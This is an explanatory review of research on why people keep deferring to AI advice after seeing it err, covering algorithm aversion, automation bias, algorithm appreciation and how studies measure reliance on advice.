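# Why visible errors by an AI fail to reduce human deference

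## What does it mean to defer to an AI after seeing it err?

Deferring to an AI means adopting its answer in place of one's own judgment. Psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers have long studied how people treat advice from machines, including after a machine has given them a wrong answer. This matters wherever a person is supposed to catch a system's mistakes, such as when doctors read a computer's suggested diagnosis or when AI developers pay people to judge a model's outputs. The developers then train models on those judgments.

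In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked 123 undergraduates 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. For 37 of the students, the researchers told the assistant to argue for the wrong answer in the first four conversations, and the screen showed the right answer after each one. In the fifth conversation, the assistant argued against the student's own answer, and 61% of the group ended up choosing the assistant's. In a survey afterward, the same students rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, and their average was 2.5 on a seven-point scale.

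Two bodies of research give opposite predictions for that student. Research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm in favour of a human judge who is no better, predicts that she will stop relying on the AI. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes a well-known result in which people avoided algorithmic forecasters more readily than human ones after watching both make identical errors. Research on automation bias (following an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it) and algorithm appreciation (giving advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm) predicts that she will keep relying on it. Both patterns appear in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies. Ten of the studies described over-reliance or related biases, with clinicians sometimes accepting wrong recommendations,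 while others found that trust collapsed after errors even though the system was performing within its expected bounds.

Some of this conflict is probably real. Some of it arises because researchers have measured different things under similar names.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See described trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves her vulnerable, a definition many later researchers have adopted. Reliance is what she then does with the agent's advice. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), which deals with AI systems that explain their outputs, distinguishes the two in this way and matches each to a kind of measurement. Researchers measure trust by asking people about it, usually with rating scales, and reliance by recording their answers, choices or bets.

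People's ratings of an AI system are only loosely correlated with their tendency to follow its recommendations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that this share was only 5.8% among dermatologists using a diagnostic aid.

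Ratings and reliance can differ partly because a rating sums up a general impression, while reliance is a decision about one case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also draws this contrast. A student who thinks poorly of the assistant may still defer to it if she trusts her own guess even less. For the fifth conversation, Jones and colleagues had deliberately chosen a question on which each student felt unsure, with average confidence at 21 on a scale from 0 to 100. In a later experiment, they chose the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and an assistant with the same record of four confirmed errors persuaded only 21% of students.

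Distrust can also lead people to check an AI's advice and then rely on it. One participant in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Someone who checks a claim and finds it sound will rightly follow the advice while still having a low opinion of the system. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points to earlier work in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system that gave it.

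The gap in the opening case calls for a little caution because the students gave their ratings after the fifth question, not when they were choosing. Still, a finding that trust drops after an error does not establish that deference drops too.

### Shown, noticed and confirmed errors

"Seeing an AI err" covers at least three situations, and one question that Jones and colleagues used can illustrate them all. A person in a canoe floating in a swimming pool takes a rock out of the canoe and puts it into the water. Does the level of the pool go up or down? It goes down, because the rock displaces its own weight in water while it is in the canoe but only its own volume once it sinks, and rock is denser than water. The researchers tried the question on 90 undergraduates, and 19% got it right.

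Suppose an AI assistant wrongly tells a user that the level goes up. The error is displayed on her screen, but if she shares the common intuition, she will not notice it. She may even count the answer in the assistant's favour, since it agrees with her.

A user who works through the displacement argument will recognise the mistake, so for her the error is *noticed*. But she sees only that her reasoning disagrees with the assistant's, and a fluent reply may convince her that the mistake was her own. Users can also see an error where there is none. The four people in five who believe that the water rises will think the assistant is wrong when it correctly says "down".

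Then the screen displays the correct answer, and the error is *confirmed*, whether or not the user had noticed it. Researchers call this ground-truth feedback. The user learns about her own judgment as well as the assistant's. If she had agreed that the water rises, she learns that they were both wrong, and if she had stuck with "down", she learns that she was the better judge.

People sometimes notice errors without any help. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, clinicians gave lower trust ratings to incorrect recommendations than to correct ones before receiving feedback on the case. But people who notice a bad answer may not lower their opinion of the adviser that gave it. When Jones and colleagues repeated their experiment without displaying the correct answers, an assistant that had been wrong four times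 persuaded people on the fifth question about as often as one that had been right four times.

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether users have noticed an error. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from a chatbot. They used a language model to sort the replies and classed 28.7% as checking or challenging the answer. The other users carried on, but some may have looked the claim up elsewhere or silently disbelieved it. It is also impossible to tell from these figures how many of the answers were wrong.

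Confirmation of an error has to reach the person relying on the AI. Techdirt's *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2026) quotes a federal judge's account of a Nevada lawsuit in which one side's motion contained citations that an AI had made up. The opposing side pointed this out at length in its reply. One of the lawyers responsible said at a hearing that she and her colleagues had not read that reply, and their amended motion still contained AI inventions. These may have been left over from the first draft, so the case is weak evidence that anyone used the AI again after the error was pointed out. It does illustrate how an error can be documented in a court file without the people who most need to know about it being aware of it.

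### How researchers measure deference

Most experiments on advice use a design that psychologists call the judge-adviser system. A participant gives a first answer alone, receives advice, and may then revise her answer. Researchers need the first answer to distinguish a participant who followed the advice from one who already had the same idea.

When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

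$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose a participant first estimates 100, the adviser recommends 150, and she settles on 130. She has moved 30 of the 50 units between her first estimate and the advice, so the weight is 0.6. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it fully.

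*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved their estimates 37% of the way towards the advice when experimenters described the adviser neutrally, 48% when the adviser sounded expert and 32% when the adviser sounded poor. The small gap between neutral and poor is only a rough guide to the effect of seeing an adviser err, because these participants mostly relied on a description and had not watched the adviser fail. The data also predate the spread of chatbots.

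The measure can be hard to interpret. A participant who moves away from the advice gets a negative weight, and one who overshoots it scores above 1. As *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out, the ratio also becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. Somebody who starts at 100, hears 102 and ends at 106 scores 3. Averages can also mislead. A mean of 0.3 might come from everybody moving 30% of the way, or from three people in ten adopting the advice while the other seven ignore it. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension portfolios, nearly a fifth of the participants did not move at all. The mean weight was 0.41 with them included and 0.51 without them. If such an average fell after an error, it would not show whether a few people had given up on the adviser altogether or everybody had relied on it a little less.

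When participants choose among options, researchers can't measure how far an answer moved toward the advice, so they count switches. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses the switch fraction, the share of cases in which a participant changed her first answer to match the AI's. This measure is stricter than counting how often the final answer agrees with the advice. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) report both figures for people who classified the same images first alone and later with supposed AI advice. Their acceptance rate includes every agreement, even when the person had already given that answer unaided.

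Participants may also switch answers simply because they are unsure. To account for this, Jones and colleagues used a chance baseline of (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the participant's confidence in her first answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula assumes that someone with no idea would switch half the time by chance and someone who is certain never would. On the fifth question the baseline averaged 40%, so the 61% in the opening case is about 20 points above what indecision alone would produce.

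Some of those who switched may also have judged the assistant's argument on its merits and found it convincing, which is not quite deference. The later experiment, with questions on which students were confident and right, offers a partial check because some students were given only the assistant's answer, without a conversation. After four confirmed errors, 6% of these students adopted the answer, compared with 21% of those who had a conversation.

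### What a fall in deference is measured against

Judging whether an error lowered deference requires a comparison. Researchers have used four standards of comparison, which can lead to different conclusions from the same data.

The most obvious comparison is with the same adviser before it erred, but this works only if the questions before and after are alike. When students disagreed with the assistant that was always wrong, 56% switched to its answer on the first question and 35% on the fourth, which looks like learning. The share then jumped to 61% on the fifth. Students had been highly confident about the first four questions but were close to guessing on the fifth, so the jump shouldn't be read as trust recovering.

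A comparison with an adviser that did not err avoids that problem, because researchers can choose both groups' questions in the same way. In the same experiment, students whose assistant had been right four times took its fifth answer 95% of the time, 34 percentage points more often than students whose assistant had made four confirmed errors. But this difference may combine a drop in deference after wrong answers with a rise after right ones.

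Showing algorithm aversion also requires comparing the AI with a human who made the same errors. Jones and colleagues did this with advisers who were either GPT-5 (a later OpenAI model) or another participant, and who had been right on all four earlier questions or on only two. On the last question, the AI persuaded 90% of participants after a perfect record and 55% after the worse one. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference small enough to be chance. Errors reduced the AI's influence more, but an AI that had been wrong half the time still persuaded slightly more people than a human with a perfect record. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of adviser they had, and 53% of those with a human partner thought it was an AI, so the study compares what the two kinds of adviser wrote more than how people react to the label.

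The last standard is the reliance that the adviser's accuracy would justify. For numerical estimates, Bailey and colleagues give 0.5 as a rational weight on advice, reasoning that the average of two independent, well-meant estimates usually beats either one. If one party is more accurate, that party's estimate should get more weight. According to *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, if people weight each estimate by how precise they think it is, and *w* is the weight they give the adviser's, then *w*/(1 − *w*) is how precise they think the adviser is relative to themselves. A weight of 0.6 implies that they think the adviser is 1.5 times as precise. If an error lowers a person's weight to 0.5, she now treats the adviser as an equal, and whether she has reacted too little or too much depends on how accurate the adviser is.

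When there are only two options and the person and the AI disagree, the simpler rule is to follow whoever is more likely to be right. The students in the opening case had some evidence about who that was. The researchers had selected the first four questions so that each student had initially got two right and two wrong, while the assistant had got all four wrong. A student had felt sure of her two correct answers, and she did not feel sure on the fifth question. But even guessing between two options should do better than an assistant with that record.

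## When does seeing an error make people abandon an algorithm?

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from five forecasting experiments. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to bet on either a statistical model's predictions or a person's. People were less willing to bet on the model after seeing how it performed. The model was the better forecaster in all five experiments, and most participants who saw both sets of results saw the model do better.

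### Betting on a model or a person

In the first experiment, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They read the files of real past applicants, with details such as test scores, essay quality and work experience, and predicted each one's eventual percentile rank among their classmates. The researchers told them that the admissions office had a statistical model that predicted these ranks from the same information.

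The researchers then randomly assigned participants to four conditions. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answer after each. Another group made no forecasts but saw the model's forecasts and the right answers. A third group made forecasts and saw how both they and the model had done. A control group skipped the practice.

Everyone then judged ten more applicants and earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. Before starting, they had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten, so nobody could use the model for some applicants and overrule it for others. On average, participants would have earned $1.78 with the model's forecasts and $1.38 with their own.

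People who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who had not. Dietvorst and colleagues plotted the share choosing the model in each condition on a chart and gave significance tests in the text. Working back from those tests, people who had seen both forecasters chose the model about 40 percentage points less often than people who had never seen it perform. (This assumes that between 30% and 70% of participants chose the model overall.)

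In two further experiments, participants ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers. People's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, and the same calculation gives a smaller gap of 12 to 16 points. In another experiment, participants judging business school applicants chose between the model and an earlier participant, and the gap was a little over 20 points.

Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both forecasters saw the model outperform the person. In three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison, these people were still less likely to choose the model than people who hadn't seen it perform. In the fourth, the smaller of the two airline experiments, the difference could have been due to chance. The researchers ran the larger one, a direct repeat with 1,036 participants, partly because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results.

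"Abandon" is a strong word for some of these findings, because most people can still choose an algorithm after watching it make mistakes. In the larger airline experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues looked separately at people who thought the model was more likely than they were to get a state exactly right. In this group, 55% of those who had seen the model perform chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

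### Confidence in the model and in the person

Dietvorst and colleagues proposed that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. The comparison that supports this is between two changes: how much confidence in the model fell among people who saw the model's results, and how much confidence in the person fell among people who saw the person's. These were the average ratings in the first experiment, on a scale from 1 to 5:

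| What participants saw | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither forecaster | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own results | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's results | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Seeing the model's results lowered people's confidence in it by just over half a point. Seeing their own results lowered their confidence in themselves by less than a tenth of a point, although they made larger errors than the model. The drop in confidence in the model was statistically significant in all four experiments that varied what people saw, but the drop in confidence in the person was significant in only one.

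That was the only experiment in which participants compared the model with another person. In the others, they compared it with themselves, so the results could reflect leniency towards their own mistakes more than leniency towards humans in general. When the forecaster was an earlier participant, confidence in the model fell by about 0.4 points and confidence in the human by about 0.2, a smaller difference but in the predicted direction. Dietvorst and colleagues also collected these ratings after participants had placed their bets, so some people may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

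Participants who had watched the model ended up about as confident in it as in themselves, and most people who were equally confident bet on the human. People generally chose the model only when they were more confident in it, and seeing its errors removed that difference. Because a single choice covered ten forecasts, a modest drop in confidence could switch a participant from relying on the model completely to not relying on it at all.

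Self-confidence also mattered. In the second experiment, everyone saw both forecasters, and the researchers varied the payment for accuracy. Some participants earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, a much easier target than five. They were as confident in the model as the others were but more confident in themselves, and fewer of them chose the model.

### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

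A common explanation for the faster loss of confidence is that people expect machines to be almost perfect. A first mistake would then lower their confidence in an algorithm more than in a human forecaster, whom they already expect to be wrong now and then.

The larger airline experiment gives some support to this. People who had seen neither forecaster (the control group) expected the model to get about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and people who had watched it forecast expected about 15. It actually got 6. People were also too optimistic about themselves. The control group expected to get about 17 states exactly right, and people who had made practice forecasts expected 8 or 9, when the true figure was about 2. Expectations fell by about half in both cases, although they started higher for the model.

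Answers to another question showed little sign of disappointment. In the smaller airline experiment, the researchers asked participants how the model had done compared with their expectations, on a scale with a midpoint of 3. People who had watched it gave average ratings of 2.99 and 3.11, depending on whether they had also seen their own results.

Another version of the perfection account is that people reject an algorithm because they think its errors rule out a perfect forecast, whereas they hope a human might make one. The 2015 data do not fit this version well. In the larger airline experiment, all four groups thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction.

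Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti later developed a related idea in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (2020), which reports nine studies with 4,820 participants. They proposed that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, so the difference between a perfect forecast and one that misses by 2 feels larger than the difference between misses of 10 and 12.

A less accurate forecaster can look more attractive if people's displeasure grows more slowly than the size of the error. Suppose, for illustration, that displeasure equals the square root of the error. A model that always misses by 4 causes a displeasure of √4 = 2 each time. A person who is exactly right half the time and misses by 10 the rest of the time causes an average displeasure of (0 + √10)/2, or about 1.6. She therefore seems preferable to the model, even though her average error is 5 and the model's is 4.

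Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works, describes several of the experiments. When two models were equally accurate on average, participants preferred the one more likely to be exactly or almost exactly right, even though it was also more likely to miss by a lot. Participants also chose between their own predictions and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. As the researchers made the outcomes harder to predict, more people chose their own, including people who recognised that the algorithm was better on average. They thought their own predictions were more likely to be perfect.

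The airline participants reported the opposite belief in 2015, so diminishing sensitivity probably can't explain the earlier results by itself. Diminishing sensitivity may matter more when a task is very uncertain. In another study that Chicago Booth describes, people who learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal kept to their own forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. An error could have a similar effect by showing people that the algorithm won't meet their standard, even if they won't meet it either.

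### Letting people adjust the forecasts

If part of the problem is being stuck with a forecast that looks wrong, people should be more willing to use an algorithm they can correct. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, tested this by asking 288 people to predict high school students' percentiles on a maths test. The researchers told participants beforehand that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

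When participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did. Another group could overrule the model completely on 10 of the 20 students, and 73% of them chose it. In an experiment with the airline task, 47% chose the fixed model and 75% to 77% chose the adjustable versions.

In a third experiment, people chose the model more often when they could adjust its forecasts, but how much they could adjust them hardly mattered. When they could not change the forecasts, 47% chose the model, compared with 71% when the limit was either 10 or 5 percentiles per forecast, and 68% when it was 2. Most people who could adjust the forecasts did not use the full amount allowed. Those with a limit of 10 moved the forecasts by 5 percentiles on average.

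In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in a preregistered study with a new task, predicting hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day. Of the people who could not change the model's predictions, 51.1% chose to use it, compared with 73.9% of those who could adjust them by up to 50 bikes. Of the people who saw charts of how the model worked, 63.9% chose it, which was not significantly different from the 60.2% among those who did not see the charts.

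People in these experiments knew the model was imperfect, but they had not watched it fail before choosing. Dietvorst and colleagues addressed this in a fourth experiment, with 818 participants. Half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged for ten students. The rest could adjust the forecasts, either by up to 10 percentiles or freely. The researchers then told everybody how far off their forecasts had been and asked how they wanted to make the next ten.

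After hearing about the errors, only the people who had been unable to change the forecasts became significantly less satisfied with the method and less confident in it. Given a choice of methods for the next round, 12% of them chose to rely on the model alone, compared with 30% of people who had been able to adjust it. The most popular choice in every group was to use the model with adjustments.

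One reason may be that people who had changed the forecasts could blame themselves for some of the error, although the experiment did not test this. Most uses of an AI assistant resemble the adjustable conditions more than the fixed one, because users can edit an answer or keep only part of it. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025), a meta-analysis of 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion, likewise found that changes to the setting in which people interact with the algorithm had the largest effects.

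### When people can follow the advice partway

Several researchers have replaced the all-or-nothing bet with advice that people can follow to any degree. In *Understanding algorithm aversion*, Prahl and Van Swol (2017) found that after bad advice, people reduced their use of an automated adviser significantly more than their use of a human one. They did not find that people generally used human advice more than automated advice. Participants also said they had much more in common with the human adviser, though they had no relationship with either, and this perceived similarity might make them more forgiving of the human.

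In his dissertation, *Mortal Versus Machine*, Prahl (2018) again found that people judged automated advisers more harshly than humans after bad advice. The difference was larger when the automated adviser had replaced a human one. A similar effect may have occurred in the original experiments, where people were more willing to bet on the model over another participant than over themselves. But those figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is loose.

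Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020, *Watch Me Improve*) asked whether people would react differently to an algorithm that got better. In the 2015 experiments, participants had rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If people abandon an algorithm after an error because they expect it to keep making the same kind of error, seeing it improve should make them less likely to abandon it.

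Berger and colleagues had 452 people estimate how many calls a call centre would receive on a given day. Participants completed eight practice rounds, seeing the right number after each, and then a ninth round for a bonus. Some practised alone and received advice only in the ninth round, while others saw an adviser's estimates throughout practice. The adviser was described as either "Prediction Software" or an "Industry Expert", but the estimates were the same.

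One version of the adviser missed by about 5.5% on average and did not improve. The other version missed by 12% in the first round and by less in each later round, until it was about as accurate as the steady adviser. Its average error was 6.3%, so people who saw it had watched an adviser with a slightly worse record. In the ninth round, the average weight of advice was as follows:

| Adviser | Not seen before | Seen making steady errors | Seen improving |
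|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Human expert | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Participants who had watched the software make steady errors gave its advice about half as much weight as participants who had not seen it before. The human expert's advice showed no such drop. When the software improved, people gave it significantly more weight than when it did not, and the software and the human no longer differed reliably. With steady errors, the average weight was 0.40 for the software and 0.64 for the human, but this difference was only marginally significant, so the evidence that people punish software more than an equally accurate person is weaker than it looks from the averages.

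It is also doubtful that a weight of 0.40, which means the advice moved people two-fifths of the way, amounts to an irrational aversion. In a trial run of a similar task, people working alone missed by 5.5% on average, the same as the steady adviser. The benchmark for equally accurate estimates is a weight of 0.5. People gave the software far more than that before they had seen it perform and slightly less afterwards, so seeing the errors brought them closer to the benchmark.

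At least one experiment found that people's reliance on advice fell no more after an algorithm's error than after an expert's. In Leffrang, Bösch and Müller's *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (2023), 87 people forecast river levels over ten rounds to decide how high to stack sandbags. Half thought their advice came from an algorithm, and half thought it came from an expert. The advice in the first round was badly wrong, and anyone who followed it lost 30% of their starting tokens. All the later advice was good.

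From the first round to the second, the weight people gave the advice changed by almost the same amount for the algorithm as for the expert. But the experiment was small, and its margin of error allows for a difference of about a quarter of the distance to the advice in either direction. By the tenth round, use of the algorithm's advice had risen by about 0.28 more than use of the expert's, though this result is also fairly uncertain.

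The design may have softened the effect of the error, because the screen showed the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, which gave participants a reason to treat one terrible forecast as a fluke. Leffrang and colleagues also asked participants about their expectations before the first round and found no clear difference between the algorithm and the expert. That could explain why participants did not react more strongly to the algorithm's mistake than to the expert's, if such reactions depend on expecting more from machines.

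The size of the error probably matters too. In the experiments in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, a separate paper with the same main title as Prahl and Van Swol's, participants were told how far off an AI or a human forecaster had been. Aversion to the AI disappeared as its reported error got smaller, or as the human's got larger. Dietvorst and colleagues had expected some such limit. Human forecasters in their experiments made between 13% and 97% more error than the model, and the researchers did not know whether people would still avoid an algorithm that was many times more accurate.

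Most of the algorithms in this research produced only a number. They couldn't defend a mistaken forecast or argue persuasively for the next one, as the chatbot did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. In the experiments where people watched an algorithm perform, the researchers also supplied the right answers or told people how large the errors had been. Berger and colleagues treat knowing about the errors as a precondition for abandoning the algorithm, since people who can't tell that it has erred tend to keep relying on it. Leffrang and colleagues cite an experiment that Dijkstra published in 1999, in which nearly 80% of participants agreed with a computer system that gave flawed advice about criminal law.

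## Why do other experiments find that people favour algorithms?

People often give more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a person's when they have not yet seen the algorithm make a mistake. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) showed this in *Algorithm appreciation* by giving all participants the same advice and telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

### The same advice under two labels

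In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received a suggestion of 163 pounds and guessed again. The man weighed 164 pounds. The suggestion was the average guess of 415 people in an earlier study. Because averaging is a simple algorithm, the researchers could truthfully tell some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants moved their guesses 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people.

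The gap was similar when 215 people predicted where songs would place on the Billboard chart, with average weights of 0.37 for advice from an algorithm and 0.21 for advice from people. It also appeared when 286 people predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable somebody would find a possible date, with weights of 0.38 for the algorithm and 0.26 for people. The researchers asked 119 academics, mostly from a mailing list on judgment and decision making, to predict the result of this matchmaking experiment. On average, they expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

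The preference weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgment. Logg and colleagues reused the airline-passenger task from Dietvorst and colleagues, but nobody saw the model perform. Before making any estimates, 403 people chose whether the model's answers or a person's would determine their bonus. Among those choosing between the model and another participant, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% among those choosing between the model and themselves. Both groups were about equally confident in the model, but people were more confident in their own estimates than in another participant's. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be a preference for one's own opinion, which would also make people resist human advice.

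Experience had a similar effect. The researchers compared 301 online participants with 70 US national security professionals, many of whom made forecasts for their jobs. Both groups guessed the weight in the photograph and forecast events such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017. The online participants gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to human advice, while the professionals gave little weight to either. Among people who received the algorithm's advice, the professionals' final forecasts were less accurate than the online participants'.

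People can favour an algorithm over a person and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment, 671 participants learned that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and that the algorithm's advice drew on estimates from 314 people. They gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. Logg and colleagues argue that the right weights were 0.5 for one person's guess and 1 for the average of 314, since one more guess adds almost nothing to such a large average. By that standard, participants underused both kinds of advice, especially the algorithm's.

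### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation researchers have focused more on people who rely on a machine when it is wrong. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people complete four half-hour sessions of a computer flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. The researchers measured how well participants caught the malfunctions that the routine missed.

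For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse than the others at catching its failures. But when monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, whether the share was constant or alternating.

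Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) give a more dramatic version of this finding in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*. They write that people still relied on an automated engine-monitoring system after a simulated catastrophic failure, but they cite a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Victor Riley, not an experiment. The abstract of the 1993 study mentions no such failure. It reports that busy people overlook a machine's misses, so they may keep relying on it because they haven't noticed it fail. The claim is therefore weak evidence that people keep relying on automation after seeing it go wrong.

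Logg and colleagues describe a 1998 study in which people working on logic problems agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from an "expert system" rather than a human. In Dijkstra's 1999 experiment, this preference persisted after participants saw the system err.

Researchers can also measure both kinds of mistake in the same people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were all aged 25 or under and had attended university. Participants looked at the wings and tail of an aircraft and decided whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right.

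In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against a picture guide. The public switched to an AI's wrong answer in 9.0% of these trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Kahn and colleagues classed 45.1% of the public's trials and 44.4% of the cadets' trials in these rounds as rejections of the AI's correct advice. They concluded that both groups were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice.

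The rejection figures are probably too high. Each participant had five easier rounds, and about four in nine rounds came with advice from an AI. This gives roughly 1,560 trials for the public and 524 for the cadets, close to the 1,592 and 516 that the researchers analysed. The analysis therefore seems to include trials in which the AI gave the same answer as the participant's first one. The researchers defined following advice as switching to it, so a cadet who correctly identified an aircraft, got the same answer from the AI and kept her answer would count as having rejected correct advice. This could account for many of the rejections, so the study is poor evidence that aversion is the more common problem.

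The results for wrong advice are more reliable, because participants could switch to the AI's wrong answer only if it differed from their own. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the advice was wrong, the public followed it 18% of the time and the cadets 8%. Military training may explain the gap, but so may the cadets' greater familiarity with AI tools, since the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

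The label mattered much less here than it did for Logg and colleagues. Neither group switched significantly more often for an AI than for a human analyst. Testing mattered more to the cadets, who switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been tested extensively as when they read that it was still being tested.

### Which explanation fits?

Some of the disagreement is about words. According to *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion*, some researchers use "algorithm aversion" only when people can recognise that the algorithm is the best option. Others use it whenever people disapprove of an algorithm that might be better. The experiments also measure different things:

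| Design | What it measures | Have participants seen the adviser err? |
|---|---|---|
| Betting on a model or a person (Dietvorst and colleagues) | Which forecaster people choose | Some have, with the right answers shown |
| Identical advice under two labels (Logg and colleagues) | How much the label changes the weight of advice | No |
| Monitoring an automated routine (Parasuraman and colleagues) | Whether people catch its failures | Only if they notice |
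| Right or wrong advice about aircraft (Kahn and colleagues) | Whether people switch answers | Only if they check the advice |
| Rating advice without acting on it | What people think of the advice | Usually not |

The best-supported explanation is that people favour an algorithm until they see it err. Logg and colleagues note that the 2015 betting experiments fit this account, because participants who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were indifferent. They say other researchers have often cited those experiments as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms, although the experiments tested the effect of seeing errors.

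In the call-centre experiment by Berger and colleagues, people gave software more weight than a human expert before they had seen either perform. After watching steady errors, they gave software less weight than the expert, although this second difference was less certain.

Seeing errors can't explain all the differences between experiments, however. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred their friends' recommendations of books and films to a computer's, and in which people imagining themselves as patients followed a doctor's advice to have an operation more often than a computer's. Neither result depended on seeing the computer fail. Dijkstra's participants, by contrast, continued to favour the expert system after it had erred.

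Another explanation, which Jennifer Logg and Rachel Schlund proposed in 2024, is that people favour humans when they answer hypothetical questions but algorithms when they make real judgments. The imagined operation fits this well. But *Worse Than Human?* (2022) found that consumers preferred to have an algorithm make decisions about them in a range of hypothetical scenarios, largely because of its cost, speed and accuracy. And the participants who abandoned the model in the 2015 experiments were betting real money on their choice, so the distinction cannot explain the effect of seeing errors.

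A third possibility is that people show aversion when they choose between advisers and appreciation when they adjust an estimate. To test this, Logg and colleagues let 52 participants in the weight-guessing task choose where their advice would come from, and 39 chose the algorithm over another participant. Berger and colleagues measured the weight of advice and found a large drop in reliance on software. Either method can therefore produce either result. An all-or-nothing choice may still exaggerate a small change in confidence, as it probably did in the 2015 experiments.

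The results might also depend on whether people have to act on the advice. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separated decision-makers, who must accept or reject a recommendation, from bystanders, who only evaluate it. Decision-makers generally preferred human advice, while bystanders showed no significant preference. The preference for humans was weaker when the decision felt remote, for example because it had little personal relevance.

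That last result may help explain the findings of Logg and colleagues, since guessing a stranger's weight is a very remote decision. But their participants had to act on the advice, often with a chance of a bonus. They also clearly favoured the algorithm, which a weaker preference for humans would not produce.

Experiments on bystanders also give mixed results. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, had people evaluate answers to economic questions and found that they did not systematically favour the human ones, as the bystander account predicts. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, found that people thought less of identical assessments when they believed an algorithm had made them. The results may differ partly because the experiments asked different questions, since people can consider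 an algorithm accurate and still think it an unfair way to judge someone.

### A meta-analysis of both patterns

The largest attempt to reconcile the two literatures is a meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues (2025, *AI aversion or appreciation?*), which covers 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They argue that people consider whether AI is more capable than humans of making a given decision, and whether the decision needs to take account of somebody's individual circumstances. They predicted that people would favour AI only when it seemed more capable and personalisation seemed unnecessary.

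The pooled results matched this prediction. People favoured AI when both conditions held (*d* = 0.27, about a quarter of a standard deviation) and favoured humans otherwise (*d* = 0.50). Guessing a weight from a photograph plausibly meets both conditions, while choosing whether to have an operation plausibly fails the second.

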